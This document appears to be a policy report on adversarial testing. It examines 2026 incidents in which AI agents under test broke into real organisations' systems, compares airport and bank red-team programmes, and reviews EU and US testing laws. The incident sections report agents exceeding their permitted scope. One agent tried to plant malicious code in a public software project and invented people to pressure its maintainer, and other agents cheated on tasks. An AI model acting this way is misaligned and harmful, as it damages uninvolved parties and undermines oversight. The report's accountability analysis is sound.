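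Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better to such evidence, but accepts that three incidents are too few to establish this. It identified all three on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but had not reached one of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the incidents.

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The next day, a Meta spokesperson confirmed a case at Meta, the third developer involved, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026).

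Google said nothing in public until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified authorities. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous view of the checks, since Gemini stopped only after guessing a password and getting in.

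After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the incidents did not establish an industry pattern. Two months later there were many more cases, but four of the six rows in the table resulted from one tester's mistake. Adding up the victims in each row would also overstate the total, because models from several developers attacked the same website. The cases are better evidence of the effects one shared fault can have than of how often such tests go wrong across the industry.

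### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, attributes the incidents to internet access that was "unintentionally made available" and an inadequate background check of a company name. Irregular's engineers had believed the name was fictional, and the check missed a little-known website that used it. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

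Irregular also says that developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that it runs at least thousands of simulations in that time. Over repeated rounds of testing, even a rare fault is likely to cause an incident. If the chance of an incident is one in 10,000 per run, which is Irregular's upper limit, the formula used earlier for repeated tries with a fake finger gives a 39% chance of at least one incident in a round of 5,000 independent runs, and a chance above 99% over ten such rounds.

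Irregular says these incidents were hard to detect because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. But in a test meant to be offline, any contact with the internet is a fault, so a monitor could check for that alone, without having to judge the agent's other behaviour. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told the news site The Record that monitoring of this kind "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

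The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* collects other objections. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular's post gave no dates and nothing an outsider could check. The post also left out the total number of incidents. Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic had described three different scenarios. Even if the break-ins shared a cause, there were several of them. Irregular now says in the post that it made sure affected parties were notified, so one of The Record's own criticisms appears to be mistaken, unless Irregular has changed the post since.

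Irregular wrote that it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google did not comment until several weeks later. Irregular later said that Google's case involved the same issue and that it had told all relevant labs in late July. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company had declined earlier in August to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. A client may have asked for confidentiality, but readers of the post would have wrongly concluded that the list was complete.

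### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Its exercise compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July.

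Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These shares are not reliable estimates of how either model would behave elsewhere. The runs influenced one another, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

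In that effort, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases were close calls that had depended on someone's vigilance.

The task may have encouraged the agents to cheat, as OpenAI's unsolved problems seem to have done. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. This is only a partial explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

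On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and before publishing its findings it also told GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of this happened. The Record contrasted AISI's report with Irregular's because AISI named the models, counted the actions and gave times. AISI and Anthropic both planned independent reviews by METR.

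### When the test is itself a hazard

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. It had removed them for the tests to measure what the model could do without them. Similarly, Irregular argues that a test without internet access can underestimate the danger, because real attackers use the internet. But an agent with hacking skill, few safeguards and an open connection can do real damage, and testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do.

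Testers can reduce this conflict without giving up much realism. A filter that refuses hacking requests hides the skill being tested, but a monitor can watch every step and affects the result only if it stops a run. OpenAI had such monitors but did not use them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It later found that running a model with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Before relying on this setup, a tester would need to know whether it also lowers the model's score.

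Whether to give tested models internet access is harder to decide. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off the models it tests from the internet entirely. This removes the immediate danger but, by Irregular's own argument, makes some results less useful. AISI is building narrower controls, and now requires staff to justify internet access rather than granting it by default. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

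OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires agents' reasoning to be monitored in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also announced a review of its requirements for outside testers, including rules on internet access, lowered safeguards, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Anthropic promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its testing contractors, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic temporarily halted training. These measures address the right faults, but each company chose its own measures and can change them.

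### What a testing regime would need

A common standard could start by addressing the mistakes these testers made. Someone who did not build the test environment should check every route to the internet before each round, and someone with authority to stop the test should watch it live. The prompt should state truthfully what the agent may touch. Every task should have a permitted solution or a way for the agent to report that it is stuck. A rule would also have to allow time for these checks, because a tester with 48 hours to deliver thousands of runs has a strong reason to skip them.

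Incident reporting needs a deadline and a list of recipients. Anthropic showed that a company can contact victims within three days of identifying an incident. The tester should also have to warn every client that used the same environment, because Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet, and Irregular learned of the fault only through Anthropic's search. Confidential reports would let a public body count incidents without naming victims who have not yet repaired their systems. Public disclosure could follow later, as it does when a researcher reports a fault in a phone.

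Liability is the least settled issue. The victims did not consent to the attacks, which may raise questions under computer misuse and data protection law. Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did not answer The Record's questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether police had contacted the companies. In its statement, Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that does not mean it accepts legal liability.

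The developer and the tester each control part of the risk, since the developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove, while the tester builds the network and may choose the target's name. Making the tester bear the whole cost might stop a university laboratory or small firm from running such tests, because one large claim could ruin it. But a tester that bore none of the cost would have less reason to check its own connections. A company whose database an agent has entered cannot tell which of the two made the mistake. It would be fairer to let the company recover its full loss from either, and to make the developer and tester agree in writing beforehand who guarantees the network's isolation and how they will divide the cost if it fails. A public tester such as AISI would need a similar agreement with the developers whose models it uses.

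## Standing red teams at airports and banks

A standard for AI testing could build on existing tests in aviation and banking. Undercover testers have tried to carry weapons through US airports for decades, and financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have large banks hire attackers to break into their live systems. These tests recur year after year, so they show more about what happens after a failure than a single attack on a phone or a car does.

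### Undercover at the checkpoint

Before 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a red team that tested airport screening. After the attacks of 11 September, one member complained that the agency had ignored the team's findings. CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, from September 2026, reports a former FAA special agent's view that the attacks should never have happened, because the government knew about the weaknesses. Nobody can now establish whether better screening would have stopped the hijackers, but the narrower complaint that testers report failures and nobody fixes them has come up repeatedly since.

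The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), set up after the September 11 attacks, runs airport checkpoints and tests them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the tests in *Aviation Security* (2019). Before a test, managers notify the airport's security director and the local police. A tester then poses as a passenger and tries to get a gun or a simulated bomb past the screeners, on their body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. Afterwards, the testers discuss the result with the screeners. By law, a screener who fails cannot do that task again until they complete remedial training.

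Headquarters staff run some of these tests and airport staff run others. GAO compared the two using about 15,600 tests from 2017 and early 2018. At checkpoints, screeners did better when their own airport ran the test, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. Screeners passed every airport-run test that GAO watched but failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the airport always used the same bag.

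Suppose that screeners find a share $d$ of weapons when they suspect nothing and a larger share $d'$ when they recognise a test. If they recognise a share $w$ of the tests, the measured detection rate is

$$m = (1-w)\,d + w\,d'.$$

Covert tests overstate how well airport screeners perform if the screeners recognise some of the tests. The real detection rates are classified, but suppose screeners find 40% of weapons normally and 95% when warned of a test. If they recognise one test in four, the measured rate rises to 54%. Apollo Research had the same problem when GPT-6 Astra suspected it was being tested.

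Defense Daily reported that TSA officials had compromised an earlier round of undercover tests by giving warning of the testers' methods and even describing one of the testers.

### The 2015 leak and the repairs that followed

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, sends out separate undercover testers. According to press reports of a leaked 2015 result, they got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* says only that screeners missed the "vast majority" at 15 airports. If the reported figures are right, screeners caught about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 12%, and even 12% would be terrible. The rate applies only to the hiding places and objects that the testers chose, which remain secret.

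John Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress that the result had not surprised his office or the TSA, whose own tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. After the leak, Jeh Johnson, then the secretary of homeland security, ordered mass retraining and an overhaul of screening procedures. This suggests that publicity prompted changes that the TSA's own test results had not, although Johnson might have ordered the same changes after a private briefing.

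The inspector general's testers ran follow-up tests at 20 airports in 2017. The public summary, DHS OIG (2017), reported faults in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. It gave no detection rate, so the public could not tell whether screening had improved since 2015. International Airport Review quotes a member of Congress who called the classified briefing "disturbing" and reminded colleagues not to repeat its contents. A test of checked baggage screening, summarised in DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), found the same three kinds of fault.

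Some failed tests did lead to changes. When TSA analysts examined test results in early 2016, they found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of object. The agency tried several changes, including having passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. It found that detection improved and introduced the procedure nationwide. HSToday reports that the TSA also changed its training in response to 56 of 62 risks it identified between May 2015 and June 2019, though new training does not prove that screeners catch more weapons.

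Faults that needed several offices to cooperate took much longer to fix. In 2008 GAO had found that the TSA lacked a systematic process to ensure that anyone considered its testers' recommendations. In 2015 the TSA created a process for managing vulnerabilities, and its inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to it. By September 2018 the TSA had resolved none of them through the process, though it had closed one because an office had changed its policy. Three had waited between four and seven months for an office to take charge. In June 2019 GAO (2019) reported that the TSA had still not closed any of the nine by fixing it through the process.

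The TSA had introduced temporary measures for some of these faults, and only three of the nine directly concerned checkpoints or checked baggage. But it set no deadline for repairing faults in its own system, even though it required screeners who failed a test to retrain before doing that task again.

The TSA accepted GAO's recommendation to set such deadlines. A bill in the Congressional Record (2019) went further. It would require the agency to give Congress a repair date for each vulnerability, or explain that a full repair was impossible, and to report the results of any retest.

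### A finding that 13 people could read

In July 2025 DHS announced that passengers could keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general's undercover testers then tried to get simulated prohibited items through, and sources told CBS News that the resulting report raised serious concerns about the new policy.

According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, DHS classified a key finding of the report as Top Secret, and Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, limited access to 13 people: three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. The list did not include the TSA's leaders.

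Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general, issued the final report on 1 November 2025, and DHS had 90 days to say whether it agreed with the recommendations and what it would do about them. On 4 March 2026 he wrote that he had received no response, written or oral. Noem had told legislators under oath that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. In late March, just after a new secretary took office, the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved". DHS said it was confident in its security and that the TSA had run more than 1,000 red team tests in the past year. That figure does not show how many tests got past security or which weaknesses were fixed.

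Airport testers have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a description of where to hide a bomb would be dangerous until the TSA had fixed the fault, which might take years if the repair required new scanners. Publishing a very low detection rate might also encourage an attacker who did not know how the testers had avoided detection. But Noem's list kept the finding from the agency that had to act on it, and it is hard to see how that protected passengers.

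GAO's 2019 audit of the TSA shows that an agency can be accountable without revealing what its weaknesses are. The public version left out detection rates and screening procedures, but stated how many vulnerabilities were open, how long they had been open, and whether anyone was responsible for them. Those facts are of little use to a smuggler, but they let Congress see whether the TSA is fixing the vulnerabilities.

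### How a regulator has a bank attacked

In CBEST, the Bank of England's testing programme, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular bank, insurer or other financial firm. The programme reached its tenth year in 2024 (Bank of England, *2024 CBEST Thematic*, 2024). European central banks developed a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since made this kind of testing compulsory for large institutions, normally at least once every three years, though regulators can change the interval.

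The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows TIBER-EU closely. It calls this threat-led penetration testing, but it is a full red team exercise. For a large bank, it goes like this:

1. Selection. The authority tells the bank to carry out a test. The rules cover systemically important banks by default, along with large payment firms, stock exchanges and insurers, but the authority can exempt an institution whose risks don't justify one.
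2. Preparation. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the bank's defenders. The bank has six months to define the scope, and both its board and the authority must approve it.
3. Threat intelligence. An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios, of which only one may be speculative.
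4. Attack. For at least 12 weeks, the testers try to reach agreed targets on the bank's live systems. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that one strong defence does not leave everything behind it untested.
5. Replay. The control team tells the defenders about the test. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, testers and defenders go through what each side did, then work together on weaknesses they found or could not test.
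6. Repair plan. Once the authority has confirmed that both sides' reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a plan. For every finding, it must give the cause, the proposed repair, an expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing.
7. Attestation. The authority issues a document confirming that the test met the rules. This does not certify that the bank is secure.

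A bank that used all the time allowed and ran the shortest permitted attack would submit its repair plan about 60 weeks after the authority first contacted it, not counting the time the authority needs for its approvals.

Attacking live systems is risky, since a mistake could stop payments or corrupt customers' data. External testers must therefore have insurance that covers negligence and misconduct. They may not attack systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation, and they must remove any malicious software they install. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens serious disruption.

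### Who may carry out the attack

An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Its members must have worked on at least five earlier assignments between them, and the testing firm must supply five references. The bank chooses and pays the firm, but cannot sign the contract if the authority thinks the firm does not qualify. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may use testers who do not meet these requirements if it records how it will manage the extra risk.

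Some institutions may use their own staff as testers with the authority's approval. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the institution or its group's technology company for the past 12 months. The institution must also have a written policy on conflicts of interest. Every third test must use external testers, and a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The Act bars banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision from using internal testers.

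The threat intelligence firm must always come from outside the bank. This is a sensible safeguard, because the bank's own testers might otherwise design scenarios around the defences they already trust.

### What CBEST keeps finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) combines the findings of 13 tests without naming the firms. Most of the faults were ordinary. Testers exploited unpatched computers, weak passwords and poorly separated networks. They found login details in spreadsheets and open file shares, and some help desks did little or nothing to check who was asking for help. Poorly tuned monitoring made attacks harder to detect early.

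The review counts 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test, but does not say how many attempts failed, so nobody can work out a success rate. It also reports that firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence above their targets. Both results can be true, because gathering intelligence is a different skill from keeping attackers out, but a firm's self-rating is much weaker evidence than a successful break-in.

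The same basic problems seem to recur. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) said that its findings "again" highlighted the importance of basic security practices, and the 2025 review still describes some gaps as foundational. Banks may not be repairing what testers find, or the problems may recur because different firms are tested each year and testers use the easiest route available. To show which explanation is right, regulators would have to publish how many of a firm's old faults remained at its next test.

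The 2025 review advises firms to check that repairs work and to look for underlying causes, which quick fixes often leave in place. It also strongly encourages firms to change testers between tests, and says regulators will ask those that haven't to explain why. The articles of the EU's 2025 regulation require a repair plan but don't tell testers to repeat a successful attack after the repair. Unless a supervisor asks for more, the next full test may come three years later and use different scenarios. A short retest of each serious fault would add little cost.

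### Two ways to divide the work

| | US airport screening | Large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The TSA and the inspector general choose airports and methods | The authority chooses the bank and approves the scope |
| Who pays? | The government | The bank |
| Who sees the result? | Officials with clearance, while the public gets a summary at most | The bank, the testers and the authority, while Britain publishes combined findings |
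| Who must repair? | The TSA, often without a fixed deadline | The bank, under a plan it must submit to the authority |

The inspector general's airport tests look more independent than the bank tests if judged only by who pays, because the TSA neither hires the testers nor writes their report. A bank pays the testers who attack its systems, much as Evolv paid for the test of its weapons scanner. But the bank cannot withhold the results from its regulator, which can follow up on the repair plan. The inspector general can only recommend repairs, and in 2025 DHS could even decide who read the findings.

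This makes the bank model the better one to copy, but it does not prove that banks repair more of their faults than airports do. Neither system publishes the share of faults repaired on time, the figure needed to compare them.

### What carries over to recognition systems and AI

The approval of testers and scope carries over easily, and could have stopped Evolv from writing its own test criteria. The threat intelligence report would also be useful, because everyone would have to agree on a threat model before the attack starts. Someone testing a school's weapons scanner could begin with the knives students have actually brought in. AI developers have a shorter record of real attacks to draw on, so a limit of one speculative scenario would probably be too strict for them.

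Giving testers a leg-up is like giving them a language model without its safeguards, and in both cases the report must state what help they had. The rules on scope, insurance and suspending a test address several of the problems that led to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents that were being tested.

The duty to repair is harder to apply outside banking. A bank controls most of the systems its testers attack, but a school cannot rewrite a scanner's software, and a phone's owner cannot improve its face recognition. For such products, the duty would have to fall on the manufacturer, and one repair could then protect every customer. Testers can find a route to a bank's payment system by trying three scenarios, but this kind of test doesn't produce the error rates that buyers of recognition systems need, such as how often a mask fools a camera.

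Timing is another obstacle. A bank's testers get at least 12 weeks for the attack alone, while Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A 60-week process would outlast many AI models. It would work much better for testing AI companies, whose staff, networks and monitoring change more slowly. A covert test could check, for example, whether warnings like the ones OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in reach the right people.

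Finally, airports and banks both test systems that are already in use. A bank stays open during its test, and a checkpoint keeps screening passengers after a failure. This is reasonable because nobody could shut these services down for three months, but the public is exposed to faults before testers find them. Passengers were already keeping their shoes on under the 2025 policy when the inspector general's testers arrived, and CBS News reported that it was unclear how much testing or risk analysis DHS had done beforehand. DHS could have run the same undercover test at a few airports before changing the rule everywhere.

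## Rules on testing AI systems before release

Few laws require anyone to test an AI system by attacking it before it goes on sale, and those that do leave many of the decisions to the developer. Laws on "testing" also differ in what they require. A developer may have to test its product, let outsiders test it, publish the results, or keep the product off the market if it fails.

A rule can impose one of these duties without the others. A large EU bank must let hired testers attack its live systems and must show its regulator the results, but it publishes nothing and stays open afterwards. People who read that a law "requires testing" therefore learn little about whether anyone independent will see the product or whether a bad result will stop its release.

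### Adversarial testing under the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to red team an AI model. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

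Article 55 does not specify who should carry out the attacks, how long they should last or what result counts as a failure. A developer can use its own staff for all of the testing. The article does not require developers to publish the results, and the authorities must keep any documents they receive confidential. A bad result does not automatically block a release, although the Commission can intervene.

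The duty has covered new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission had to wait another year to enforce the rules by demanding information, getting access to a model or ordering a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined to do so in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

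The Code goes further than the Act on outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices, which require signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Signatories must also give these evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

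A developer can skip the outside evaluators in two cases: if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception is sensible for a small update. The second is easier to abuse, because the developer decides how much money, time and access to offer, and bad terms make evaluators harder to find.

The Code also comes close to imposing a duty to withhold models that are too risky. Signatories must define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and may release a model only if they judge its risks to be within that level. Because the developer writes the criteria and makes the judgement, the rule is more effective against a company that would otherwise ignore its own test results than against one that sets a lenient limit.

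### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

The AI Act has a second set of testing rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or identifies people in a crowd. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the changes made in July 2026.

Article 9 requires the maker to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake, which would include McAfee's taped speed-limit sign. Article 15 does not mention red teaming, but a maker would find it hard to show that a system meets this requirement without having testers attack it.

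The phrase "probabilistic thresholds" is promising, because most of the tests of phones and scanners published no threshold at all. Suppose a maker decides that a certain fake may succeed on no more than a share $p$ of attempts. If none of its attempts succeeds, the number it needs to show this with 95% confidence is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

That is 59 attempts for a threshold of 5%, and 299 for 1%. The Act does not specify $p$, $n$ or how good the fake has to be. Technical standards may specify them, but until they do, a maker could meet a strict threshold by testing with a poor fake, just as a school's scanner would do well if tested only with knives it already detects.

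The high-risk rules bar a maker from selling a system that does not meet the requirements. A maker that later learns its product falls short must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and security found in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This information goes to the customer and not necessarily to the public, but it would have helped a school district like Utica's when it chose its weapons scanners.

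The makers of most stand-alone systems on the high-risk list check their own compliance. Remote biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the maker has followed the official European standards. The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models.

None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

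Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from these rules unless their makers change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A private company could therefore keep using an older system for years without anyone having tested it under the Act.

### Why phone unlock is not on the list

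The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers "remote biometric identification", which means working out who somebody is, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is one-to-one verification, which means confirming that a person is who they claim to be (Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording). The Act's *Recital 54* gives "unlocking a device" as an example.

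The European Commission's published examples of systems outside this high-risk category include face recognition that unlocks a smartphone, logs a customer in to a bank account, or controls who can operate dangerous machinery or enter a power facility. They also include a corridor that scans people as they walk into a concert, if those people registered beforehand, because they are taking part knowingly.

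Face ID, Windows Hello and all the phones that consumer associations opened with a photo therefore fall outside Article 15. The Commission's examples do not mention the payment terminals that Kneron fooled, but these are very probably outside too, because a customer paying at a terminal takes part as knowingly as one logging in to a bank.

The exclusion makes more sense given the harm the legislators had in mind. Recital 54 bases the high-risk label on the danger of biased results and discrimination, for example when a camera wrongly matches a passer-by to a list of suspects. Failing to recognise a phone's owner does less harm, because the owner can type a PIN. But this reasoning covers only harm to the person in front of the camera. When a thief unlocks the phone with a photo, the absent owner is harmed, and the list of high-risk systems does not take account of how easily such a fake succeeds.

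Two other kinds of system in the earlier cases are probably not covered either. A weapons scanner like Evolv's looks for metal objects and does not identify people, and none of the areas on the list clearly includes school entrances. Cars have their own approval rules, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. So Article 15 describes the tape attack on a road sign quite well, but it would not have required Tesla or Mobileye to test for it.

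### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of biometric readers

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with some exceptions such as cars. Its main requirements apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. The maker must assess the product's security risks, protect it against unauthorised access and test its security regularly. It may not sell the product with a known exploitable vulnerability, and it must deal with vulnerabilities found later, normally for at least five years. Fines for breaking these requirements go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

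The Act lists biometric readers, such as a fingerprint lock on an office door, among its "important" products. Their makers can assess their own products only if they follow the relevant European standards, and otherwise need an outside body. A phone does not become an important product just because it contains a fingerprint sensor or a face camera, so this stricter procedure does not normally apply to phones, including those that failed the photo test, and their makers can assess them on their own.

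Until a regulator decides a case, it will be unclear whether a phone that unlocks for a photo has a "known exploitable vulnerability". The weakness is known once a consumer association publishes its test result, and holding up a printed photo is a very practical attack. The maker could reply that the requirements depend on its own risk assessment and that, as Fairphone argued, Android does not let weak face unlock authorise payments. A regulator could reasonably reject this defence, because an unlocked phone exposes more than payments.

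One duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that somebody is actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. They do not have to report under this rule when a laboratory fools a phone in a test for a magazine, but they might if they learn that a thief has done the same.

Companies looking for a testing method can also use EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute on basic security for AI models and systems. It requires developers to test what they release as part of a security assessment, and recommends that they use independent security testers. The standard is voluntary, so the requirement binds only companies that have agreed to it, for instance in a contract.

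### The federal government's voluntary approach

The United States came closest to a national rule with the 2023 executive order that defined AI red teaming. The order required developers of the largest models to give the federal government the results of their red team tests. It did not require them to publish those results, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

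Federal testing before release now depends on agreements with individual developers, including agreements made in May 2026. CAISI's earlier work on ChatGPT Agent shows that voluntary access can lead to quick repairs, but an agreement covers only the companies that sign it.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as the companies' promise to police themselves. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

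Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see what a tester with three days' access cannot, such as a late change to the safeguards or a warning that managers ignored. The value of the pledges depends on terms beyond access, above all whether the evaluators may publish without the company's approval. A company could also end the arrangement after an embarrassing finding.

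### California and New York require disclosure

The states have passed binding laws, most of which concern disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act generally require developers to assess their models' risks and disclose how they manage them. The developer decides how to test and reports the results in a document such as a system card.

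New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* adds that this office and the state's attorney general will share enforcement. The office could later specify how developers must test, which the law leaves open.

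The New York legislature weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The strictest duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version passed in 2025 had barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law appears to have dropped this ban, which would have been a true duty to withhold a model from release.

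New York probably does not require an audit, though published accounts disagree. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that a developer needs a single independent audit when it becomes large enough for the law to apply. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) lists third-party audits among the provisions left out of the final law, and the law firm Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York. These two accounts are more specialised, and the audit reported by Capitol News Illinois may come from an earlier draft.

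California's legislature has considered two bills on outside assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given some legal protection to developers that chose to take part. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill would have required developers to have their models tested. AB 1405 still addresses a real problem, because Evolv could call its tester independent without meeting any official definition of the word.

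### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls this requirement a first.

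The law requires the developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and uses third parties to test for them. The auditor, who need not attack the model, reads the documents and examines internal controls to check whether the developer has followed the law, then reports any material departures.

If a developer promises in its framework to give outside red teamers two weeks with every new model but gives them only three days, the auditor should report it. If the developer promises only three days and provides them, it passes, even if an attacker breaks the model on the fourth day. Cooley describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification, which is accurate if "verification" means checking that the developer followed its own plan, not that the model resists attack.

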